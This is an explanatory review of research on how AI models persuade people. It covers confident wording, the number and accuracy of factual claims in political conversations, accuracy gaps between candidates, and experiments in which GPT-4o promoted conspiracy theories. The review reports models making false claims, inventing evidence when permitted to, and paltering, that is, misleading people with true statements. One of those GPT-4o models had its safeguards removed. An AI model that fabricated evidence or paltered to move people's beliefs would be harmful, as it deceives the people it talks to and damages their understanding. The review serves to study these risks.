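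Counting words from a list measures confidence only roughly. "Right" and "well" count as boosters whatever they mean in the sentence, as in "the right answer", and the hedges include "about" and "would", which often express no doubt. None of the lists contains "definitely", although Claude used it repeatedly in the sample conversations ("this is definitely The Scream"). When one quiz taker asked a human persuader how confident they were, the persuader answered "very", which counts as a booster. But the counts would miss a flat assertion such as "it was the terrier", which sounds quite certain without a booster.

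Next came a *mediation analysis*, a way of estimating how much of one thing's effect passes through another. Here the question was how much of Claude's advantage passed through its use of maximizers. The calculation has two steps. The analyst first estimates how much more often Claude used maximizers than people did, which is *a*. The analyst then estimates how much compliance rose with maximizer use when comparing persuaders of the same type, which is *b*. Multiplying the two gives the *indirect effect*:

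indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words, and each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with about 10 more points of compliance. Multiplying the two gives about 1.5 points of compliance.

The researchers then put maximizers, boosters, hedges, word count and emotional tone into one model. Claude's total advantage in this model was about 7.9 points of compliance. Maximizers accounted for 1.4 of those points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7), and none of the other factors had a statistically significant indirect effect. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that making extremely confident claims may have helped Claude to persuade people.

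There are good reasons for their caution. The experiment randomly assigned the persuader but not the persuader's words, so *b* is only a correlation and, as with flattery in the reasoning quiz, causation could run the other way. The difference in wording was also tiny, at 0.15 extra maximizers per 100 words. That is about one extra maximizer per 670 words, roughly the amount Claude wrote in a ten-question quiz. One more "totally" is unlikely to have persuaded many people. More likely, maximizers tend to appear alongside something else that does persuade, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

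Word count may matter even though its effect was not statistically significant. The best estimate was that length accounted for 4.8 points of Claude's 7.9-point advantage, more than three times as much as maximizers did. The confidence interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so length might explain all of the advantage or none of it. Claude nearly always wrote much more than people did, so the analysis had little chance of separating the effect of long messages from the effect of talking to Claude.

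DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude did, and they were again associated with higher compliance. But DeepSeek was less persuasive than Claude overall, so if maximizers helped, something else about DeepSeek's messages must have cancelled out the benefit.

None of this shows whether the AI sounded more certain when it was lying. The researchers did not report the markers separately for right and wrong answers, and the mediation analysis used one compliance score per quiz taker that combined the two. So the result applies to Claude's persuasive style in general. It would be useful to know whether Claude used "totally" more often when it had no good evidence, much as the models in the reasoning quiz used less mathematics when they had to defend a wrong answer. The sample conversations don't answer this, since Claude sounds about equally sure in all of them.

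### The opposite result in a study of experts

A larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared several newer models with people ranging from members of the public to champion debaters, mostly in conversations about UK policy. The AI was again more persuasive, but this time it used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than people did. Adjusting for all three did not reduce its advantage.

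The subject matter may explain some of the difference. Someone who wants to persuade you that Darwin didn't sail on the Beagle has one fact to dispute and very little time, so they can do little except sound sure. In an argument about policy, a persuader can cite costs, statistics and examples from other countries, and so has less need of words like "absolutely".

The instructions differed too. In the quiz, the researchers told Claude to write short, casual messages with the occasional typing mistake and to adapt its style to the other person's tone. Those instructions are likely to produce chatty phrases like "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade by providing information, and the messages averaged 294 words. Some of what looks like a model's natural way of arguing therefore comes from the prompt the researchers chose.

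The people may also have written differently. The quiz used ordinary participants, who often sounded half-hearted. One recommended the correct answer by saying that "new Zealand sounds better". The later study included debaters and professional fundraisers, who have more practice at sounding convinced. A change in the human comparison group can reverse the result even if the AI writes as before. The models had changed as well, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than a year older than some of those in the later study.

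It is also possible that maximizers never mattered. The quiz's researchers tested several features in an exploratory analysis, and the only significant one involved a very small difference in wording. The later study checked this finding, and it didn't hold up. In both studies, AI persuaders hedged less than people and wrote about five times as much. Hedging didn't predict compliance in the quiz, so length, or whatever the extra words contained, is the more promising explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found stronger support for it in the number of factual claims.

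It would be fairly simple to test directly whether emphatic wording makes arguments more persuasive. Researchers could have a model write a set of arguments, add or remove words of certainty while keeping the facts and length the same, and randomly assign people to read one version or the other. If the emphatic version were no more persuasive, developers could focus on the content of the arguments instead of words like "absolutely".

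### Whether human lies have a recognisable style

It is doubtful that human lies have a recognisable style, so even a reliable difference between Claude's wording and people's would not show that Claude's falsehoods lack the marks of human lying. One reason to expect such a style is the mental and social burden that Schoenegger and colleagues associate with lying. If that burden affected how people write, their lies would look different from their honest statements, and a model's falsehoods might not show the same signs.

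The evidence from written lies is inconsistent. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a survey of research on whether deception leaves a trace in writing style, covers several studies of fake online reviews. In some, people recruited online wrote fake hotel reviews that were less specific than genuine ones, perhaps because the writers had never seen the rooms. But another study compared fakes by ordinary people with fakes by experts, and the experts' reviews did not lack detail. One set of fake hotel reviews was unusually complex, while fake reviews on Amazon were unusually easy to read.

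If a cue disappears when the liar knows the subject, it probably signals ignorance rather than lying. A large language model resembles the liar who knows the subject. When a quiz taker asked for evidence that Luther was a first name, Claude described an entry in the register of an Augustinian monastery in Erfurt. The human persuader, asked about the same name, could only offer "Luther Martin, Unrelated". A lie detector that looked for missing detail would therefore catch the person but not Claude.

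The review studies don't offer an obvious cue that works for liars of every kind. Exaggerated feeling is one possibility, since it turned up in the study that covered both experts and non-experts, but a truthful review by a guest who loved the hotel would show it too.

### Reviews of hotels where nobody stayed

An early comparison of human lies and AI falsehoods also used fake hotel reviews. In a 2024 paper, the communication researchers David Markowitz, Jeffrey Hancock and Jeremy Bailenson contrasted "intentionally false" human communication with "inherently false" AI communication. A person who invents a hotel stay knows that it never happened. A language model's first-person review is false whether or not the model intended to deceive, because it cannot stay at a hotel.

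That distinction also applies to the quiz. The person who claimed to have read Darwin's letters could have been telling the truth, whereas Claude's history of science class could not have existed. This kind of false statement is unusually easy to spot because a checker doesn't need to know anything about ships.

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), a study of how well people recognise AI text, summarises a comparison by Markowitz and his colleagues of AI reviews with genuine human ones. The AI reviews were more analytical in style and more positive in emotional tone. The positive tone resembles the exaggerated feeling in some human fakes, but the analytical style may just be how language models write. The two sets of reviews differ both in who wrote them and in whether they are true, so this comparison can't show whether AI reviews resemble lies or just other AI text. That requires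 a comparison with fakes written by people.

The kind of writing also matters. The same 2025 study describes earlier work on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, in which the model answered questions objectively and formally while people answered more emotionally. This is nearly the reverse of the hotel result, presumably because a request for a hotel review invites more enthusiasm than a factual question does. The hotel findings may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would argue about Darwin's ship, and the age of the models is a further reason for caution.

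*MAiDE-up* (2024), by other researchers, repeated part of the comparison on a much larger scale, with 10,000 genuine hotel reviews and 10,000 written by a GPT model, spread evenly over ten languages. People found it difficult to tell the two apart, but the reviews differed noticeably in style, structure and meaning, and detection software trained on examples could identify the AI ones accurately. This supports the idea that AI reviews have a style of their own. But the collection has no fake reviews written by people, so the software may simply have learned to tell a person's writing from a model's.

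No published replication seems to compare current models with people who are deliberately lying. One would need reviews of the same hotels from guests, from people paid to pretend they had stayed there, and from a model given the same instructions as the pretenders. Some of the pretenders should know hotels well, because otherwise the model's knowledge of detail could be mistaken for a difference between AI and human lies.

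## Political conversations in which more claims brought more errors

When someone argues for a higher state pension age, each factual claim they make could be true, slanted or false. Researchers can count these claims by picking out every statement that a fact-checker could look up. The number a persuader makes in one conversation is its *claim volume*.

The largest collection of these counts comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 models, ranging from small ones that can run on a laptop to leading systems of the time, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The researchers told each model to argue for a position on one of 707 issues, and they balanced left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants rated their agreement with the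 position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect was the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. In the average condition, it was 9.4 points after about nine minutes of chat.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. Claims that scored 50 or less counted as inaccurate. Two professional fact-checkers then reviewed 198 of the messages. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their preprint that the fact-checkers' results correlated strongly with the models', at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for their accuracy.

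These correlations mean that the models and the professionals ranked the messages in a similar order, but they could still differ on the share of claims they would call false. A checker that took ten points off every score would correlate just as well. All 198 messages also came from one version of GPT-4o, which was not among the least accurate models. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than as exact error rates. GPT-4.5, for instance, was 56% accurate in one experiment and 72% in another with the same type of instruction.

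### Facts worked better than stories

In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Another was to use lots of high-quality facts and evidence. Several were based on research into how people persuade each other, and included telling stories, pointing out that other people agree, and appealing to the target's own moral values. One was *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before making any argument.

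The request for facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the target added less than half a point.

Stories and careful listening may still persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these techniques may be especially disadvantaged when an AI uses them, perhaps because people find it less empathic. Researchers developed deep canvassing for doorstep conversations, where the canvasser has made an effort to visit, which a chatbot hasn't.

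Instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of opinion change. The correlation was 0.77, but it is very uncertain because it compares only eight instructions (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared models and training methods. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions, and 75% among models that companies had already trained for public use.

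### A growing share of wrong claims

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. However, the changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate too.

The clearest case is the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. When instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. So asking for high-quality evidence raised the number of inaccurate claims from about two per conversation to nine or ten. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

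Training had a similar effect. The researchers built a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the target's mind. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for false claims, but the selection process did not penalise them.

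The same pattern appeared between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, so this comparison can't identify the cause.

Finally, the researchers looked at what happens when someone combines everything that works. They used machine learning to predict which combinations of model, instruction, training and personal information would be most persuasive, and examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions:

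| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.8 |
| Accurate claims per conversation | about 4.7 | about 15.8 |

The last two rows are simple multiplication, for example 22.5 × 0.30 = 6.75. They are approximate, because the error rate may differ between conversations with few claims and conversations with many. (The preprint had slightly lower figures of 22.1 claims and 29.7%, which give 6.6 inaccurate claims.)

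In the most persuasive conditions, a target heard between seven and eight times as many inaccurate claims as in the average condition, and more than three times as many accurate ones. Most of the increase in errors came from the larger number of claims. If the error rate had stayed at 16%, 22.5 claims would have included 3.6 inaccurate ones, four times the average. The higher error rate nearly doubled that 3.6.

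The error rate may be higher because a model has a limited number of well-known facts that support any given position. It can use the best ones if it needs only five, but if it needs 25, it may have to include statistics it recalls only partly and studies that don't exist. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The researchers asked for high-quality facts, and the models produced a mixture of true and false claims that all supported the assigned position. That looks more like bullshit or honest error than lying. However, as in the reasoning quiz, nobody checked whether the models had the correct information when they made each false claim.

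### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Conversations that were more persuasive also contained more false claims. The false claims may have made the conversations more persuasive, since a persuader who can invent evidence always has the evidence it needs. Or they may be a by-product, because a persuader who makes more claims will get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the by-product explanation, and they have several pieces of evidence for it.

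In one condition, researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.157).

This is a weak test, though, because the model's claims were rated only slightly less accurate when it was told to make things up than when it was told to use good evidence. The increase of 2.5 percentage points is one more false claim in every 40. If each claim adds about 0.30 points, the extra fabrication in a conversation with 20 claims would add at most 0.15 points, far too little for the experiment to detect. The model may have ignored the instruction to make things up, or the fact-checker may have missed some of its fabrications.

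A different training method gives better evidence. The researchers trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. At least in this case, the training raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive (persuasion rose by 0.3 points, which was not significant).

The researchers also compared all their conditions in a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome when the others stay the same. In simplified form, it was:

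persuasion = *a* + *b* × (total claims) + *c* × (inaccurate claims)

The estimate of *c* was not significantly above zero in any of the three experiments, so conditions with more inaccurate claims were not reliably more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims.

The result counts against the idea that falsehoods have a special persuasive power, but it leaves open how much they contributed as ordinary claims. The total includes the inaccurate claims, so an accurate claim adds *b* to the prediction and an inaccurate one adds *b* + *c*. If *c* is zero, a false claim adds as much as a true one. False claims would add nothing only if *c* were equal to −*b*.

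If each claim, true or false, adds 0.30 points, the 6.8 inaccurate claims in the most persuasive conditions would account for about 2 of the 15.9 points. Deleting those claims would lose the 2 points, but replacing them with true ones would lose nothing. This estimate is rough, because the 0.30 comes from comparing whole conditions and may not hold for each claim. Still, it shows why "means or by-product" is partly a false choice, since the falsehoods may have persuaded people even though the models didn't need them in order to persuade.

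### Against debaters and canvassers

The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders. The 2026 study of experts by Hackenburg and colleagues used much the same kind of conversation but included human persuaders. Each persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, such as abolishing the two-child limit on benefits or keeping the monarchy.

The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They ran a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited back roughly the top tenth. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, and paid them to research these in advance. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. The best performer in each group won £1,000, except among the ordinary members of the public.

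| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, a 54% increase that took them from about 3 to about 4.6, still far fewer than the AI's average of about 37.

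The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. This is the clearest difference in tactics between people and AI in either study, but it is partly due to the design. The researchers told every model to put information first, because that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, while people could argue as they liked. A model without that instruction might also tell more stories. A person who has to type each reply within a minute or two may ask a question because it is quicker than remembering a statistic.

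### Slowing the AI down

In the same study, the researchers tested whether the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. Elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI's 294-word messages came almost instantly. In a "constrained" condition, the AI had to wait about as long as a debater before each reply and to keep its messages to about 51 words. (The models were bad at keeping to a word count, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the overall average matched.)

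The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The estimate makes a difference of more than about 1.7 points in either direction unlikely.

The slower AI seemed more human to the targets, but they rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Both ratings fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

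This experiment comes closer than the comparison of the eight instructions to showing that volume causes persuasion, because the researchers deliberately changed how much the AI could write. But it can't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because shorter messages also leave less room to explain, answer objections and sound thorough.

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, even though the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters about 4.6. The researchers' analysis assumes that each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, so each extra claim matters less than the one before. On that assumption, the drop from 37 claims to 12 suggests that a doubling adds about 2.6 points. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters by between 3 and 4 points.

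The debaters must therefore have gained something from whatever else they did, perhaps from choosing better facts or from using stories, values and questions. At equal claim volumes, with the slowed AI included, people were 1.4 points ahead of AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Without the slowed AI, the estimate was 0.9 points in the AI's favour, also not significant. Claim volume could thus account for most of the gap between people and the AI at full speed, and people could still have persuasive methods of their own that counting claims doesn't capture.

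The researchers also found that claim volume explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect among the human groups alone. But that analysis included only four groups, and they differed in skill and preparation as well as in how many facts they used. Elite debaters probably make better arguments than the average person in several ways.

The number of claims may also matter less when the aim is to get people to do something. In a separate experiment, the AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 17 pence and the canvassers by about 6 pence. The researchers had told the AI only to explain what a donation achieves, yet participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about, including stirring emotions and building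 up from small commitments to larger ones. The AI may have used these techniques without being told to, which would make it more like a human fundraiser than the policy conversations suggest. Alternatively, people who had just been persuaded to donate may have rated everything about the conversation more highly.

### Accuracy per claim and per conversation

The AI models in the 2026 study included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. Some were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. An AI that argues by making many factual claims is therefore not necessarily less accurate than a person.

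An AI with the same error rate as a person can still tell people more falsehoods, because it makes more claims. Suppose that a debater and an AI both get 10% of their claims wrong. The debater, who makes an average of 4.6 claims per conversation, says something false in fewer than half of their conversations. The AI makes 37 claims per conversation and gets three or four wrong on average, about eight times as many as the debater.

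Targets in the 2026 study barely noticed which persuaders were inaccurate. The correlation between the actual and perceived accuracy of a persuader's claims was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that correlation shows that actual accuracy can explain only 0.25% of the variation in perceived accuracy.

That is less surprising given the pace. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so someone who received 37 claims got a new one about every 23 seconds, while also reading the rest of each message and writing replies. The people in the paid quiz who grew warier of Claude had only one important claim to judge, and they sometimes knew the answer, but few people know offhand what the two-child limit costs or how many countries have returned museum objects.

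If people can't tell true claims from false ones, both kinds should be persuasive. The study offers some support for this, since the total number of claims a persuader made predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. If only the accurate claims had worked, counting the false ones as well should have made the prediction worse.

### More errors for candidates on the right

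Accuracy also depended on which candidate a model supported. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, models were less accurate when they supported the candidate further to the right. On a 100-point accuracy scale, models supporting Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower than those supporting Kamala Harris. The gap was about 6 points between models supporting Karol Nawrocki and Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland, and 2 or 3 points between those supporting Pierre Poilievre and Mark Carney in Canada.

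The fact-checker could have been biased, since it was itself an AI model, with web search, from the company Perplexity. Lin and colleagues tested a similar Perplexity model on 207 news articles that three professionals had already rated, and it agreed with their average rating better than the professionals agreed with each other. They also showed 80 of the AI's statements about the American candidates, together with the fact-checker's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, this balanced group agreed with every verdict. The second test is limited evidence, because people who have just read a confident verdict may be inclined to accept it.

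The American result also held for other models. Lin and colleagues gave 12 other models the opening messages of 400 participants and scored only their first replies. The gap between the candidates was even larger, at about 49 points. But models were about equally accurate when arguing for and against a Massachusetts proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs, so they don't make more errors on one side of every political argument.

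Lin and colleagues suggest that the models copy patterns in the human text they learn from. If people who write in support of a candidate make more false claims, a model arguing for that candidate will tend to repeat them. This would explain why models from different companies share the gap, since they learn from much of the same public writing. It would also mean that some of the falsehoods in AI persuasion began with people and that the models repeated them, much as the car seller repeated the previous owner's claims.

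Alternatively, the models may have had fewer true and useful facts for one side and invented claims to fill the gap. Scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. That would require tracing the inaccurate claims to find out whether anyone had made them before.

Accuracy in the American conversations rose with each message. The researchers estimated that the accuracy gap between the cases for the two candidates was about 35 points in the AI's first message and about 9 in its fourth, mainly because the case for Trump became more accurate. This seems to count against the idea that a model uses its best facts first and then runs out. But these models had different instructions from those in the UK experiments, and replies from the people they were trying to persuade may have led them to make better-supported claims.

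The Canadian experiment also offers evidence on whether falsehoods are what persuades people. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, its accuracy fell by almost 5 points, and the increase in the share of people who would vote for Poilievre after a conversation supporting him shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. The AI became both less accurate and less persuasive, which is hard to explain if inaccuracy was what persuaded people. But the effect on vote choice didn't shrink significantly for the other three candidates, Carney and the two Polish candidates.

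These accuracy scores are a poor measure of misleading statements, so an AI that paltered in a political conversation would look honest on them. In one of the American conversations, the AI argued against a tax on the unrealised gains of households worth more than $100 million. The fact-checker scored the message 95 out of 100, even though it noted that the message was biased and focused on the drawbacks. In another, the AI vouched for Trump's trustworthiness and mentioned his "legal challenges" without saying that a court had convicted him. The fact-checker noticed the vagueness but still gave the message 90.

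### Ordinary argument, or too much to check

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford takes an optimistic view of this kind of research. He argues that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that supporting a claim with facts matters more than the usual psychological tricks. On this view, AI adds scale because it can have a persuasive conversation with anyone at any time, which used to require a person. Stafford also considers a more pessimistic case, in which the facts are made up.

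Much of the evidence supports him. Models were most persuasive when told to give reasons, and less so when told to make moral appeals. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research on people found that messages with more information tend to persuade better. The coached debaters used more facts after studying the AI. Appealing to evidence also looks like the opposite of manipulation.

Evidence persuades rationally only if people examine it, and a correlation of 0.05 suggests that they mostly couldn't. A listener has a fair chance to question each claim when a debater makes three, but has to take most of them on trust when there are 37, and may then be responding to how much there is to say for a position rather than to whether it is true. If so, the AI is using a familiar human tactic, but with so many claims that it works for a different reason. The fact-checks can't show whether people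 weighed the evidence or were swayed by the amount of it, and this probably varied from person to person.

How long the effects lasted is only weak evidence of whether people were persuaded rationally. Jones and Bergen expect a rationally persuaded person to stand by the new view, but people also forget good arguments. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the targets of the 2026 study again several months later, the AI's effects had largely faded, but those of human persuaders had too.

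As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, much human political persuasion is already selective or misleading, so the harm or benefit of AI persuasion depends partly on what it replaces. A voter who talks to an AI about pensions instead of reading a careful briefing may end up with six or seven false beliefs. If the voter would otherwise have seen only a slogan, the conversation may also add 15 or 16 true beliefs, but with no easy way to tell them from the false ones.

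## Arguing for conspiracy theories with and without permission to lie

In the political conversations, models made many false claims, but these didn't seem necessary for persuasion, since extra inaccuracy brought no extra persuasion. A more direct test is to forbid false claims, keep the persuader's goal the same, and measure how persuasive it still is. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this with conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

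The researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only people who answered between 25 and 75, so nobody started as a firm believer or sceptic. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again afterwards. Popular topics included the Kennedy assassination, 9/11, covid and election fraud. A fact-checking model with web search rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

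### Belief moved in both directions

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the research organisation FAR.AI had removed nearly all the safeguards, and the second used the ordinary GPT-4o. In both, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as the altered one, so its safeguards made almost no difference. The third experiment used the ordinary model again but told it to stick to the truth.

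| | Safeguards removed, may lie | Ordinary model, may lie | Ordinary model, truth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | 13.6 points | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief when the AI argued against it | 12.1 points | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

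(A false claim here is one that the fact-checker scored below 40 out of 100. The percentages cover only concrete claims that bore on the theory, of which there were 12 or 13 in an average conversation.)

When the models were allowed to lie, they raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it. Everyone in these experiments was unsure, so this fits the reasoning quiz, where the truth advantage almost vanished for targets who were only 50% confident.

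The averages do not show that large changes in belief were more common after debunking than after promotion. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking persuaded fewer people, but those people gave up their theory more completely. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because the average participant started at 55 and so had more room to fall than to rise.

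Some people did become nearly certain. One participant in the second experiment started 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supported it with fabricated evidence. During the conversation, the participant moved from tentative worry to writing that "we need to stand up to people in power", and finished 99% confident.

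Participants also thought more highly of the AI that promoted the theory than of the one that debunked it. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. General trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after promotion (0.52 points against 0.37 on a seven-point scale). In the second experiment, the difference in trust was not statistically significant, but the other differences remained.

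These ratings don't necessarily mean that the promoting AI argued better or more warmly. Participants had chosen theories they found at least partly believable, so the promoting AI was agreeing with them, while the debunking AI was contradicting them. The promoting AI may also have made more new claims because it invented some of them.

### Corrections and public posts

After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them. In a second conversation, a model that could read the whole earlier exchange rebutted the false claims in it one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the promoting conversation. Participants who had talked to the ordinary model also ended below their starting point, by 3.2 points. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails finished at 10%.

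People can therefore let go of these new beliefs quite easily, at least under ideal conditions. The correction came within minutes, from a model that had access to exactly what the participant had heard, and after the researchers had admitted to the deception. Someone who had the same conversation at home would get none of this help. The researchers corrected everyone, for good ethical reasons, so the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted. More is known about how long reductions in belief last. *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a magazine article in Slovene by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, describes earlier work in which a conversation of about eight minutes reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

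The fourth experiment tested four newer models from different companies and asked participants to write a mock social media post. This produced the clearest advantage for the truth. Conversations that debunked a theory greatly improved what people wrote, while conversations that promoted one had little effect on the posts. Changes in private belief were therefore a poor predictor of what people would share. The reason is unclear. Perhaps a person whose confidence has risen from 55% to 68% is curious about a theory but not ready to endorse it to friends. People may also need something definite to say in a post, and a debunking conversation gives them an explanation to use.

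### Taking away the permission to lie

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to persuade but to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", even if the theory it was promoting was false. When it argued for the theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against the theory, it was about as persuasive as before.

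Conversations contained about as many concrete claims in the third experiment (12.0 on average) as in the second (12.6), counting both directions together. Participants who heard the case for a theory heard roughly three false claims per conversation in the second experiment and fewer than one in the third, but probably about as many claims in all. In the policy conversations, the number of claims explained much of a persuader's effectiveness. Here persuasion fell by more than half even though the number of claims stayed about the same, so something about their content must have mattered.

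This is the strongest evidence in any of the experiments so far that false claims caused some of the persuasion. Debunking did not become significantly less effective, as it should have if the third group, which the researchers recruited separately, had simply been harder to persuade. It should also have become less effective if the instruction had made the model dull or overcautious in general.

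However, part of the drop has a different cause. The January 2026 version of the paper reports that the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the truth-only conversations. These conversations reduced belief by an average of 14.4 points, which lowered the average for the whole group. The researchers read 60 of them and found that the model often started by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it set out accurate facts. GPT-4.5 did something similar in the reasoning quiz when it had to defend an answer that the arithmetic ruled out.

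It is possible to work out roughly how persuasive the model was when it did what it was told. If *x* is the average rise in belief in those conversations, then:

0.85 × *x* + 0.15 × (−14.4) = 4.8

The 4.8 is the overall rise in the January version, and *x* comes to about 8 points. So when the model kept to its assigned position, being truthful cost it about a third of its effect, from roughly 12 points to 8. The remaining loss, from 8 points to fewer than 5, came from conversations in which it changed sides. (The January version describes the effect in the conversations where the model complied as a 67% reduction compared with the second experiment. Its other figures suggest that 67% is what was left.)

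The model presumably changed sides most often on theories with the weakest evidence, which would make the remaining conversations look better than they should. To account for this, Costello and colleagues looked only at theories the model was willing to argue both for and against. Promotion was still 3.2 points weaker than debunking, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038).

Instructing a promoter to use only true claims weakens its case and sometimes leaves it with no case to make. Only the first effect reflects how much the false claims themselves had added to the argument.

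### What was left without the lies

An effect of 8 points is still considerable for a model that made mostly true claims while arguing for mostly false theories. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true claims next to each other so that they implied something false.

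For example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe how people who doubt the official account of 9/11 often say that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. This is true, but it misleadingly suggests that the hijacked planes couldn't have brought down the towers. Burning jet fuel gets hot enough to take away more than half of the steel's strength, so the towers could have collapsed without the steel melting. A fact-checker would still give the claim about melting a high score, as it would the car seller's remark that his car started in the cold.

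The evidence that the model paltered, or misled people with true statements, is indirect because it comes from accuracy scores and changes in belief. In the January version, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments when the researchers looked only at the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy, so a promoter didn't need many falsehoods to persuade people. But accuracy also differed by topic, and the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more real evidence behind them, such as those involving an actual cover-up, rather than theories the model defended with especially clever palters.

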